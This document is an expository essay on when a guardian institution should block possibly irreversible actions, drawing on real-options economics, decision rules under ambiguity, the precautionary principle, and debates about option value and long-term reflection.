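If the rival is certain to act, the company gains 62 in every row by going first, however large the harm, which is Tan's result. If there is a reasonable chance that the rival will wait, a larger harm is a strong reason for the company to wait too. Tan mentions a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which models the choice before a race begins and finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of being first. So whether a large shared danger restrains people depends on what they expect one another to do, and a guardian might be able to change those expectations.

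One of Tan's two proposed changes to the payoffs is a liability that only the leader bears. In his model of a winner-takes-all race, D is the loss if the system proves unsafe. A liability of 2D, payable in that event, makes the leader wait until the players' combined expected gains cover their combined expected losses, though the player who comes second still expects to lose. Tan admits that no company could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still help. He also wants the leader to forfeit the money for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. This penalty differs from the one in his formula and is much smaller. For a loss of 100, the formula requires a liability of 200, but a forfeit of 40 that applies whatever happens has the same effect.

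His other proposal is to share the prize. If the loss is 100, promising the second-place player 40 percent of the prize removes the suicide region, and if the loss is 1,000, the share has to be about 49 percent. Nobody gains by going first if the shares are equal.

Tan is less confident about monitoring. If each player can verify that the other is years from success, both have time to be careful. But a player who learns that the other is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

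A guardian that could bind every party would remove the pressure to race, because each company would know that its rivals had to wait too. The companies might even be grateful, since each would prefer a general delay to a race. But the pressure could return when the guardian lifted the block, if the whole prize then went to whoever moved fastest.

A block that doesn't bind everyone is much weaker. In the running example, blocking improves the world's prospects by 10. If somebody outside the guardian's reach has a 90 percent chance of going ahead anyway, the improvement is only 1, and the burden falls on the people who obeyed the block. A partial block can also do harm. Suppose the bad outcome is worth −1,000 and has a 40 percent chance of happening if the outsider acts, compared with 30 percent if an insider, whom the guardian can block, acts instead. If permitting the insider would keep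 the outsider from acting, blocking is worse once the outsider's chance of going ahead is above about 73 percent. But a guardian should be slow to accept this argument from the insider, because every participant in a race has a reason to believe it.

### Blocks that people see coming

An expected ban can also make people act sooner. The red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird of the American South, nests in old pine trees. The Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to harm the bird or damage its habitat, so landowners whose pines attract it may lose the right to cut them. They can avoid this by cutting the trees while they are still too young for the birds.

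Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael looked for this behavior in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), using data from 1984 to 1990 on more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina. Plots closer to known woodpeckers were more likely to face restrictions soon. The closer a plot was to woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to harvest it, and the younger the trees were at harvest.

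The two results together fit an attempt to avoid the law better than they fit ordinary forestry. An owner who expected no restrictions would have little reason to cut younger trees because woodpeckers lived nearby. The law protected the birds where they lived but encouraged people to destroy the places where they might have lived next. The study can't prove what each landowner was thinking, though, and land near woodpeckers may differ from other land in ways that affect logging.

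The same thing could happen to a guardian. The company in the running example would choose to wait if it had no rivals. But if it thinks there is more than a 24 percent chance that the guardian will later ban the action even if it proves good, it should act now. The threat of a block would then cause the irreversible action that the guardian wanted to postpone.

Announcing a block long before it takes effect is therefore dangerous, and so is a reputation for never lifting one. A temporary block that begins on the day it is announced leaves no time to act before it starts. If the guardian can't move that quickly, it can still reduce the rush by credibly promising to permit whatever turns out to be harmless.

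## When no probabilities can be given

To decide what to hold back, the guardian has so far needed p, the probability that nobody can undo a bad outcome, and the size of the harm. For an action unlike any in the past, it may have neither figure. Economists call this ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. The first settlement of another star would be an example. Economists use "risk" for gambles with known odds, such as a lottery.

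### Three decision rules

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without a single set of probabilities:

- Maximin ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.
- Maxmin expected utility works out what each option is worth on average under every probability the decision-maker finds plausible, and picks the option whose lowest average is highest.
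- Minimax regret picks the option that could fall least far short of the best choice, whichever plausible probability turns out to be right.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain reasonable axioms will act as maxmin expected utility prescribes.

Suppose the guardian in the running example knows only that p is between 40 and 90 percent. Permitting the action is worth 62 − 30p, which is 50 at the lower end and 35 at the upper end. Blocking it until the news arrives is worth 42 whatever p is.

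The guardian blocks under maximin, because a permitted action could end at −80 (the immediate 20 minus the harm of 100), while a block can't end below zero. It also blocks under maxmin expected utility, because the lowest expected value is 35 for permitting and 42 for blocking. It permits under minimax regret, because the most it can lose relative to the other choice is 7 if it permits (when p is 90 percent) and 8 if it blocks (when p is 40 percent).

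| Range for p | Value of the bad outcome | Maximin | Maxmin expected utility | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–50% | −100 | Block | Permit | Permit |
| 40–90% | −100 | Block | Block | Permit |
| 50–90% | −100 | Block | Block | Block |
| 0–100% | −50 | Block | Permit | Permit |
| 0–100% | −100 | Block | Block | Permit |
| 0–100% | −1,000 | Block | Block | Block |

Under maxmin expected utility, the guardian blocks if the top of the range for p is above the blocking threshold. Under minimax regret, the guardian blocks if the middle of the range is above it. When the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, both rules lead to the same choice as the ordinary rule for a known p.

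Maximin blocks the action in every row, including the fourth, where delay loses more than the news could save. A guardian that followed it would block any action that could end worse than doing nothing.

Maxmin expected utility is less extreme, but it gives a lot of power to whoever sets the range. An official who wants to block a choice only has to argue that 70 percent is conceivable. *Robust Investment Decisions and The Value of Waiting to Invest* points out that the method replaces the best estimate with the worst case, so the quality of the estimate no longer matters.

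Minimax regret is awkward too, because its answer depends on how the guardian measures regret. The table compares average results for each value of p. If the guardian compares final outcomes instead, permitting could leave it 80 worse off than blocking, while blocking could leave it at most 20 worse off than permitting. It would then block in the second row.

### How ambiguity differs from risk

Nishimura and Ozaki (2007), in *Irreversible investment and Knightian uncertainty*, studied how ambiguity affects the value of waiting. They modeled a firm that owns a patent and has to build a factory to use it. The firm is neutral toward ordinary risk, but it judges every plan by the least favorable probabilities it finds plausible. They found that greater risk makes the opportunity to invest more valuable, while greater ambiguity makes it less valuable.

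Nishimura and Ozaki's working paper *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2002) explains the result with a two-period example much like Pindyck's widget factory. The table applies their method to Pindyck's figures. Its last row adds an optimistic firm, which uses the most favorable probability instead.

| Case | Build now | Wait a year | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of $150 or $50 | $300 | $386 | $86 |
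| Greater risk: even chance of $160 or $40 | $300 | $436 | $136 |
| Ambiguity: the chance of a rise is 40 to 60 percent, and the firm is cautious | $200 | $309 | $109 |
| The same ambiguity, but the firm is optimistic | $400 | $464 | $64 |

Greater risk raises the value of waiting, as it did in Pindyck's model. For the cautious firm, ambiguity lowers the value of waiting, but it lowers the value of building now by more, because a firm that waits can still decide not to build. Risk and ambiguity are therefore both reasons to wait, but only risk makes the opportunity to build more valuable.

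In their main model, profits move at random from year to year. The firm is sure of the volatility but not of the average growth rate, so it uses the lowest rate it finds plausible. Suppose the factory costs $100, the discount rate is 4 percent, volatility is 20 percent and the firm expects no growth. Without ambiguity, it should build once the working factory would be worth $200, which takes a profit of $8 a year. If the firm thinks profits might shrink by as much as 2 percent a year, their formulas lower the required value to about $158 but raise the required profit to about $9.50 a year.

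Under ambiguity, the firm waits for business to be better than before until it builds, even though it builds at a lower multiple of cost. The multiple falls because the firm has already marked down the value of the factory, not because ambiguity has made it bolder.

A decision-maker who prepares for the worst may also abandon her plan when news changes her view of what the worst case is. Nishimura and Ozaki avoid this problem by assuming that the worst case she sees today matches the one she would build up by taking the worst case at each later date. A guardian that promised to lift a block after good news would need its beliefs to be similarly consistent over time, or people would have little reason to trust the promise.

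Ambiguity doesn't always favor waiting. In earlier work on job search, the same two economists found that it makes people wait less, because accepting a job ends their exposure to the unknown. A firm's exposure starts when it builds a factory, so ambiguity gives it a reason to wait.

A guardian could be in either position. Suppose it also can't say how likely a block is to close the opportunity for good, except that the chance is at most 50 percent. Blocking is then worth 21 at worst, instead of 42. If p is still between 40 and 90 percent, permitting is worth at least 35, so maxmin expected utility now favors permitting. The guardian is as cautious as before, but it now takes into account that the outcome of blocking is ambiguous too.

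### An optimist's option value

*Quasi-option value and hard uncertainty* (Basili 1998) extends quasi-option value to cases where information is too imprecise for ordinary probabilities, and treats the result as a premium on preservation. *Quasi-option value under ambiguity* (Basili and Fontini 2005) proposes a way to measure this value. It assumes an optimistic decision-maker, so the value rises with ambiguity, the opposite of what Nishimura and Ozaki found.

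Basili and Fontini's example is a 20-year lease on an offshore field of 50 million barrels. Developing the field would cost $1.6 billion and bring in $1.52 billion, so the company should not do it now, but the option to develop later still has value. They value the option at $38.9 million using the price at which traders offer to sell oil and $38.5 million using the price at which traders offer to buy it, and take the higher figure. The formula and inputs they print seem to give about $90 million and $89 million instead. With either pair of figures, ambiguity adds only about 1 percent to the option's value.

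They suggest that this extra value could lead to a more conservative policy on natural resources. That is plausible for the lease, where developing now would lose money anyway, but it doesn't hold in general. The optimistic firm in the table above values its opportunity more than the cautious one does, but the gap between the firms is larger for the value of building now, so the optimistic firm has less reason to wait. The two pairs of economists disagree mainly because they assume different attitudes, and a guardian can't tell from the facts of a case which attitude to take.

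A guardian could assign probabilities anyway and revise them as evidence comes in. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) models a planner who doesn't know whether the social cost of pollution is on a rising or a falling trend. She watches the cost change and pays for a permanent cut in emissions once she is confident enough that the trend is rising. The confidence she requires increases over time. She waits longer if the cost is more volatile, the usual real-options result. But if the two possible trends are further apart, she acts sooner on average, even though she starts out more uncertain. This approach avoids the worst-case reasoning of the other models, but it requires a starting probability and a continuing supply of evidence.

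### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and diplomats have responded to unknown probabilities with the precautionary principle. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The United Nations climate convention and a San Francisco ordinance contain similar wording. Stronger versions would forbid an activity until someone shows it is safe.

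The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of strong versions of the precautionary principle, objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that they forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. For example, a strong principle would forbid both approving Golden Rice and withholding it from children short of vitamin A, because nobody could prove beyond doubt that either was harmless.

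Defenders reply that this objection doesn't apply to the principle that governments have endorsed. Under the Rio wording, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, but nobody is required to prove safety. Defenders also see the principle as advice about what to take into account, not as a method of calculation. They argue that regulators who consider only the harms they can measure will overlook others that could be disastrous.

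This is a good answer to the charge of paralysis, but it gives the guardian little guidance. Knowing that uncertainty does not excuse permitting an action is not enough to know that blocking it is right.

Sunstein himself defends two narrower versions of the principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) gives three grounds for the second version. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of avoiding catastrophic losses. Politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. And regulators may face uncertainty, in which they can't assign probabilities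 at all.

"Irreversible" also needs a narrower meaning than the ordinary one. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) observes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon can never spend it working, and a five-year delay in drilling for Alaskan oil loses five years of having the oil. He separates two ideas that environmentalists may have in mind. One is option value, which he thinks suits climate change. The other is that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from anything people might gain in exchange. This second idea doesn't favor any particular policy, but a guardian that puts every outcome on one scale, as in the running example, risks missing this difference.

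Sunstein's first version is close to quasi-option value, and it avoids his own objection because a regulator can compare the price of an option with what it protects. But an option's value depends on probabilities. Without them, the regulator knows she should be willing to pay something, but not how much.

Public opinion is a poor guide to how much to pay for precaution. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, surveyed people about three possible dangers in drinking water, including the weed killer atrazine. On average, respondents who thought atrazine endangered them would pay $229 a year to remove it. Those who weren't sure would pay $168, about twice the $83 that those who thought they were safe would pay.

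For traces of prescription drugs, average willingness to pay was $157. By the usual American valuation of a life, that would be reasonable if the traces killed about 5,100 people a year, roughly as many as die of injuries at work. The doses in water are typically less than a thousandth of the smallest dose with a medical effect. Willingness to pay fell as press coverage increased, which Viscusi and colleagues attribute to people getting used to the issue. They argue that mottos such as "better safe than sorry" can draw money away from larger and better-known dangers.

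The comparison with deaths is rough, because respondents may have been worried about illness, and the questions described the chemicals in alarming terms. Still, a guardian that answered to the public would probably face pressure to block anything unfamiliar.

### Working without a probability

A guardian only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. If the bad outcome is worth −1,000, the threshold is 6.7 percent, so experts whose estimates of p range from 10 to 90 percent would still agree on the ruling.

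A limit on the harm can be just as useful. In the running example, delay gives up 20. If the harm can't exceed 20, neither can the avoidable loss, so the guardian can permit the action without knowing p or the chance of a bad outcome. Without a limit on the harm, the threshold can be arbitrarily low. The guardian should therefore ask people who predict an enormous harm to explain how it would happen.

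Comparison classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the new one, can provide a rough upper bound for p. If people have succeeded every time they tried to undo similar actions, three successes are enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that p is below 67 percent. Lowering that bound to 6.7 percent takes 44 successes, and lowering it to 0.67 percent takes almost 450. Past cases are therefore most useful when the possible harm is moderate, and can rarely justify an action that might be catastrophic.

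These figures also depend on the new case belonging with the old ones, which is usually what people dispute. Farmers can normally stop growing a crop variety, but an invasive species is very hard to get rid of once it has spread. A newly engineered plant could go in either group, and the choice may decide the ruling. A guardian that isn't sure which group is right can work out p for both and check whether the ruling changes.

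Physics is a better guide than history to whether some actions can be reversed. Nobody can recall a radio message sent to another star, because nothing travels faster than the message. If a probe left 50 years ago at a tenth of the speed of light, a ship travelling twice as fast could catch it in another 50 years. If the probe were travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light, even the fastest possible pursuer would need about 5,000 years. The guardian can treat a launch at that speed as irreversible even though nobody has attempted one.

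Similarly, people can undo the release of something that copies itself only if they can remove it faster than it multiplies. An organism that doubles every month will be about 4,000 times as numerous after a year. If monitors would take a year to notice a problem, the guardian should ask whether anyone could remove 4,000 times the original release before the next few doublings.

Physical limits can also count in an action's favor. A remote base that needs regular supplies from Earth to survive can't spread by itself, and its owners can close it by bringing the crew home. The guardian would then have to watch for when the base could supply itself, and treat that step as a separate action.

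## When values are uncertain and later choosers may err

A guardian can use physics to help judge whether people could undo an action, but not whether they will want to. In most of the economic models discussed so far, the decision-maker knows what she wants and is waiting to learn a fact, such as next year's widget price. During a long reflection, people would also be waiting to learn what to want.

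### Why unsure people want longer menus

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied a person who first chooses a set of options and later picks one from it. For example, she might book a restaurant in the morning and order in the evening. If she already knew what she would feel like eating, a menu would be worth no more to her than its best dish. In Kreps's model, she can prefer a menu with both fish and steak to a menu with only fish and to a menu with only steak.

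He made two main assumptions. Extra dishes never make a menu worse, and if they add nothing to a short menu, they still add nothing after that menu grows. He proved that such a person acts as if she had a list of tastes she might have by evening, and valued a menu A at

V(A) = Σ over s of [max over a in A of U(a, s)]

Here s is a possible taste and U(a, s) is what dish a is worth to someone with that taste. Suppose fish is worth 10 under one taste and 2 under another, and steak is the reverse. A menu with only one dish is worth 10 + 2 = 12, but a menu with both is worth 10 + 10 = 20. Fisher and Hanemann's formula for waiting with learning has the same form, since it also picks the best option in each case before combining the cases.

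Kreps later reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies, developments a person can't describe beforehand. This interpretation suits a long reflection, because people can want room for future moral ideas without listing them. But the theorem only describes someone who wants flexibility, and doesn't show how much she ought to want.

Her choice of menus also reveals little about how likely she thinks each taste is, because a strong taste she will probably never have can lead to the same choice as a mild one she probably will. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, recovered an essentially unique list of possible tastes by studying a richer set of choices. Ahn and Sarver added what the person actually picks in the evening, which also reveals the probabilities. They use both sets of choices to identify when she anticipates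 her later choices correctly and when she overlooks some tastes completely. A guardian couldn't check this beforehand, because nobody would have made the later choices yet.

Dekel and colleagues also dropped the assumption that extra options never hurt. Someone on a diet may prefer a restaurant that serves no desserts, because she doesn't trust herself to refuse one.

### Saving a resource for people with unknown tastes

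In *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998) asked how much of an irreplaceable resource to leave to generations who may value it differently. People in industrial countries seem to value clean air and rainforests far more than they did a few decades ago. Their descendants may value them even more, or may live happily in a more artificial world.

Chichilnisky and Heal (1993) give a two-period version in *Global Environmental Risks*. Society divides a fixed stock, such as oil, between now and later. Using an amount c₁ now brings utility u(c₁). The utility of using c₂ later will be (1 + α)u(c₂) with probability q, or (1 − β)u(c₂) otherwise. The best division depends only on the average multiplier,

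Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β)

The table applies this to a stock of 100, with logarithmic utility and no discounting. The two possible later tastes are equally likely.

| Later taste for the resource | Γ | Best use now |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to stay the same | 1 | 50 |
| 50 percent stronger or 50 percent weaker | 1 | 50 |
| 50 percent stronger or unchanged | 1.25 | 44 |
| 50 percent weaker or unchanged | 0.75 | 57 |

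Uncertainty alone makes no difference, as the second row shows. Society should leave more only if it expects tastes to strengthen on average. Beltratti and colleagues prove the same result for a model that runs forever, in which tastes may change at an unknown date. It holds even if society dislikes uneven consumption, because possible increases and decreases in the strength of tastes average out.

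This does not contradict the case for keeping options open, because the later generation in this model has no real decision to make. It will use all the oil left to it, whether it likes oil a lot or a little. The news therefore changes nobody's choice and has no value, as in the running example when both outcomes are worth having.

Forests are different because people also benefit from leaving them standing. Suppose cutting a hectare always yields timber worth 1, the discount rate is 4 percent, and when S hectares are left, the last one provides benefits of 4/S a year. People should stop cutting when 100 hectares are left, because the last one then provides benefits worth 4 percent of its timber value each year. If their taste for forests were 50 percent stronger, they should stop at 150, and if it were 50 percent weaker, at 50.

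Suppose there is a 4 percent chance each year that people's taste for old forest will permanently strengthen or weaken, with both equally likely. Until that happens, they should keep about 117 hectares, even though they expect no change on average, because they can cut the extra trees if their taste weakens but can't bring back an old forest if it strengthens.

Timber has a fixed value in this illustration, but in Beltratti and colleagues' model, each extra unit people consume at once is worth less than the one before, so they may want to spread out the cutting. The best stock can then be larger or smaller than if tastes were certain to stay the same, and it is smaller if the chance that tastes will strengthen is low enough.

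### When this matches a lower discount rate

An earlier discussion paper, *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992), reports that allowing for uncertain future tastes is sometimes equivalent to discounting future benefits at a lower rate. The 1998 model contains a simple case. If tastes for using the resource will change at a known date T, today's planner values the stock left at that date at

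Γ · e^(−δT) · W

W is the stock's value at T if tastes do not change, and δ is the discount rate. If Γ is above 1, she would get the same figure by ignoring the change in tastes and discounting the remaining stock at a rate of δ − ln(Γ)/T. With a Γ of 1.25 and a discount rate of 4 percent, that rate is about 3.6 percent if the change comes in 50 years and about 1.8 percent if it comes in 10.

The match holds only if tastes strengthen on average, and only for the value of what is left at T, because people go back to discounting at 4 percent afterward. If tastes are likely to weaken, the equivalent rate is higher.

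A single change in tastes also could not offset ordinary discounting over a very long reflection. To cancel 10,000 years of discounting at 4 percent, people would have to multiply the value they place on the result by a 174-digit number.

### What the later chooser does with the news

These models all assume that the later chooser uses the information well. Chichilnisky and Heal state this explicitly in another example, where preserving a resource has option value "provided that we choose optimally later". Kreps's diner likewise orders the best dish for whatever taste she turns out to have.

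In the running example, permitting the action now is worth 32, and blocking it until the truth is known is worth 42. The 42 depends on somebody keeping the block in place if the action turns out to be bad. Suppose that with probability m the later chooser permits the action whatever she has learned. Waiting is then worth 12 in that case, the average value of the later gamble, and 42 otherwise:

(1 − m) × 42 + m × 12 = 42 − 30m

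Waiting beats acting now only while m is below one-third. Above that, the guardian gains too little from the information to make up for the immediate 20 it gives up.

Later choosers can go wrong in other ways. The last column below shows how likely each kind of chooser must be for acting now to be better than waiting, assuming that the later chooser would otherwise use the news well.

| Later chooser | Value of waiting if she decides | Acting now is better if her probability is above |
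|---|---|---|
| Permits whatever she learns | 12 | 33% |
| Tosses a coin | 6 | 28% |
| Blocks whatever she learns | 0 | 24% |
| Permits only if the action is bad | −30 | 14% |

The third row matches the earlier case of an opportunity that closes while the guardian waits, and the last row matches the earlier case of a misleading study.

Errors by the later chooser also affect actions that people could undo. Someone who would permit a bad action would presumably not reverse one either. If p is again the probability of irreversibility, the guardian should block when

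p × (1 − m) × avoidable loss > cost of delay

With a perfectly reliable later chooser, blocking was justified only if p was above two-thirds. If the later chooser's chance of error, m, is 10 percent, that threshold rises to 74 percent. If m is above one-third, no value of p justifies blocking.

### Keeping bad options open

So far, a later chooser's unreliability has been a reason to act now. If the possible harm is much larger, her unreliability becomes a reason never to act. The guardian then has to compare a block that people can lift later with a permanent block, which is worth zero.

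| Value of the bad outcome | Permit now | Wait, with a reliable later chooser | Waiting is best while m is below | Best choice above that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 32 | 42 | 33% | Permit now |
| −1,000 | −238 | 42 | 14% | Never permit |
| −10,000 | −2,938 | 42 | 1.4% | Never permit |

In the last two rows, the guardian is like the diner who wants no desserts on the menu. Foolish successors could also use any option it keeps open for wise ones, and the harm from a small chance of foolish successors outweighs everything the wise ones could gain.

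However, a permanent ban is also irreversible, and the guardian would be basing it on its present beliefs. If the guardian has invented or exaggerated the harm, later people lose a worthwhile option and can't correct the mistake. A guardian that distrusts its successors this much should be at least as worried about its own judgment, since it will have thought about the question for less time than they will have.

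### Where option value is weakest

The chance that later choosers will err also depends on how well things are going. This objection first arose in a debate about human extinction. Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill had argued that people who don't know whether the future will be good should still prevent extinction, because survivors can decide later what to do. In MacAskill's version, humanity could even let itself die out later if its prospects looked bad enough, but it couldn't reverse extinction.

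Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, replies that option value requires someone who can act on better information later, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. Future people would do so only if they were both able and motivated to change course. But people who are wise, powerful and well coordinated would probably have a good future anyway. The futures people fear most involve great power without wisdom or coordination.

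*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the EA Forum, makes the same point about futures with enormous suffering. If their inhabitants could stop, reflect and agree to do better, things would hardly have become so bad. The post quotes Lukas Gloor, who thinks most future suffering would come from events that pass a point of no return rather than from plans people adopt after years of careful thought. Anthony DiGiovanni, also quoted there, says that if people settle distant stars before reflecting together, the distances could prevent them from coordinating later.

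Suppose humanity's future has an 80 percent chance of being worth 100 and a 20 percent chance of being worth −200, for an average of 40. If people could always stop a bad future, making it worth zero, the average would rise to 80, so the option to stop would add 40. If people in the bad future had only a one-in-ten chance of stopping it, the option would add 4.

The post recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives. It explicitly rejects letting humanity die out, and nothing in this argument supports doing so, because the future in this example is worth having even without the option.

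The objection also applies to the guardian, because m should be the probability that the later chooser permits the action given that it is bad. Permitting a good action is not a mistake. Suppose later choosers permit everything 20 percent of the time. If they do so equally often whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 36 and the guardian should wait. But if they do so half the time when the action is bad and only about 7 percent of the time when it is good, the overall rate is still 20 percent, but waiting is worth only 27, so the guardian should permit the action now.

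Such a link is plausible for some actions. For example, a technology might be dangerous mainly because reckless governments would misuse it, and the same governments would be the ones to lift the block. The link is less plausible when the uncertainty is about something like whether a distant planet already has life, which has little to do with the quality of government on Earth.

### How far the objection reaches

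The objection is strongest against the claim that survival alone preserves the power to choose well. A reader of the post complained that its title made it sound like a case against all attempts to preserve options. A guardian's attempt would be more specific. Some of the actions it could block, such as letting one faction take permanent control, would put bad decision-makers in charge, so blocking those actions lowers m for every later decision.

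Gloor still thinks option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so. Even after careful reflection, some risk of terrible outcomes would remain for people to reduce. Later generations might also discover that failing to act can cause more suffering than people now expect. If people conclude after long reflection that creating happiness matters a great deal, the future may by then contain more happiness than now seems likely.

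In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that this kind of option value is small, but they are more hopeful about later people's values. If later people care about moral reflection, they should be better at it than people are now, because they would probably be more intelligent and rational, know more, inherit better philosophy, and have more time and resources. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think later people's values are more likely to agree with what people today would endorse on reflection than to oppose it.

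Brauner and Grosse-Holz think values unrelated to ours are much more likely than values exactly opposed to ours. In the earlier table of later choosers, this makes the coin-tosser more likely than the one who permits only bad actions. But they warn that indifferent people can still do great harm through side effects. For example, people developed factory farming because they wanted meat, and most had no wish to hurt animals.

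The objection also leaves out how reliable present choosers are. In the running example, permitting the action now is worth 32 on the guardian's own estimates. If the people making those estimates are biased in favor of acting, the true figure may be much lower. Evidence that later choosers will be unreliable supports acting now only if present choosers are more reliable.

### Whose later judgment counts

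The value of waiting also depends on whose values we use to measure it. Beltratti and colleagues let later people decide how much a forest is worth to them, so a stronger taste for forests makes forests more valuable. In a moral inquiry, a change of mind instead counts as evidence about something people may have been wrong about all along. The change may also mean that people's values have become worse.

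A commenter on the post argues that keeping options open works best when the options are one's own, and that even then a person may later become selfish or corrupt. Humanity as a whole may choose the opposite of what the commenter would, for example by imposing cruel punishments or accepting a huge risk of suffering for a chance of something wonderful. If beings wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, the commenter would take no comfort in their first pausing to consider whether the paperclips should be green or blue.

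The guardian can ignore this question if later people will permit the action whatever they learn. The later outcome is then the same whether the guardian acts now or waits, so its value cancels out of the comparison, and the delay loses 20 by anyone's standards.

If later people may refuse an action, the same forecast of what they will think can support either permitting it now or waiting, depending on whether the guardian would call their change of mind a discovery. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that they will come to see even the supposedly good outcome as worth −100, and so block the action whatever the facts are. Waiting is worth 29.4 whether they are right or mistaken. If they are mistaken, permitting now is still worth 32, so the guardian should permit. If they are right, permitting now is worth −80 in the case where they change their minds and −1.6 on average, so the guardian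 should wait.

### Values that the reflection itself changes

A long reflection might produce such changes through the way it makes people live. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker draws a different lesson from Aristotle's defense of slavery than MacAskill does. Aristotle lived in a society that depended on slaves, so philosophers in a long reflection might be equally blind to what is wrong with whatever their own society depended on.

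Irreversible decisions that made humanity safe enough to reflect could create a similar blindness. Stocker's examples include a world government to prevent nuclear war, altered human minds, and lives extended so that people could see the results. People who owed their safety or intelligence to such a change would hardly judge it neutrally. Stocker also wonders why people who had enjoyed a shared philosophical project for 10,000 years would want to end it. If they never did, they would resemble the chooser who blocks no matter what she learns.

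Nobody can expect new evidence to shift their own beliefs in a particular direction, which gives the guardian a partial test of whether a change in people's views counts as learning. If the guardian can already predict that centuries under a block will make people more hostile to space settlement, it can consistently either accept that change as well founded and become more hostile now, or keep its present view and not count the change as learning. The test doesn't apply to tastes, since a planner can expect her grandchildren to love forests more than she does without loving them more herself.

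The test can't detect a bias that nobody foresees. To detect one, the guardian would need to compare people who live in different conditions. If communities with different histories, institutions and interests reach the same conclusion, those differences can't easily explain it. A belief found only among people who benefit from the block would be much weaker evidence. Conditions that everyone shares, including the block itself, would remain untested.

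People may never agree, even if nobody is biased. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if one exists. Stocker doubts this, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that real goods can conflict. The classical and Christian traditions have influenced each other for two thousand years without merging into one ideal. Brauner and Grosse-Holz likewise allow that people's conclusions may depend on where they start, or that their values may drift in no clear direction.

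Disagreement about the best way to live is less of a problem for a guardian than it seems, because the guardian needs a judgment about only one action at a time. People who disagree about how to live may still agree that a particular action would be a disaster. If they disagree about the action too, waiting helps only while new arguments still change people's minds.

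## Setting the guardian's rule for blocking

A guardian that ruled on actions one at a time would still face thousands of them, usually without knowing which ones people could undo. It would need a procedure that officials could apply to each case. The economists discussed so far did not write for a guardian, so its procedure has to extend their results. The figures used to work it out are invented.

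With p again standing for the chance that nobody can undo a bad outcome, the basic rule is to block an action when

p × avoidable loss > cost of delay

If the bad outcome in the running example is worth −1,000, the avoidable loss is 300 and delay loses 20, so the blocking threshold is 20/300, or 6.7 percent.

Suppose 5 percent of the actions that reach the guardian are irreversible, and it can't tell which. It should permit all of them, because 5 percent is below the threshold. Compared with blocking everything until the news arrives, it gains 20 on each reversible action and loses 280 on each irreversible one, for an average gain of only 5 per action. A test that could identify the irreversible actions would be valuable, because they cause all the losses.

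### Testing whether an action can be undone

Suppose a test catches 90 percent of irreversible actions and clears 80 percent of reversible ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 actions.

| Test result | Irreversible | Reversible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Cleared | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A flagged action has a 19 percent chance (45 in 235) of being irreversible, which is well above the threshold, so the guardian should block it. A cleared action has a chance of about 0.7 percent, so the guardian should permit it.

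About four in five of the blocked actions will be reversible, so people whose projects the guardian stopped could fairly complain that most blocks were unnecessary. But the test is still much better than permitting everything.

| Policy | Average gain per action, compared with always blocking |
|---|---|
| Permit everything | 5 |
| Block only what the test flags | 13.8 |
| Know which actions are irreversible | 19 |

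The test is therefore worth up to 8.8 per action to the guardian. A perfect test would add another 5.2, with 3.8 from ending needless blocks and 1.4 from catching the irreversible actions that the first test missed. Ending needless blocks would add more because they are 38 times as common as missed actions, while each missed action loses only 14 times as much.

If the bad outcome is much worse, at −10,000, following the same test gains only 0.3 per action, because the five missed actions lose almost as much as the 760 correct permissions gain. Catching 99 percent of irreversible actions instead of 90 would raise the gain to 13.7. A guardian should therefore try to reduce false alarms when the possible harm is moderate, and misses when it is catastrophic.

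Ecologists who screen imported plants face the same problem. Few imported species become weeds, so even an accurate test flags mostly harmless ones. Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, calls this the base-rate effect. He thinks it may explain why some ecologists report impressive accuracy while another calls attempts to predict invasions futile. Both can be right, because a test can catch most weeds even when most of the plants it flags are harmless.

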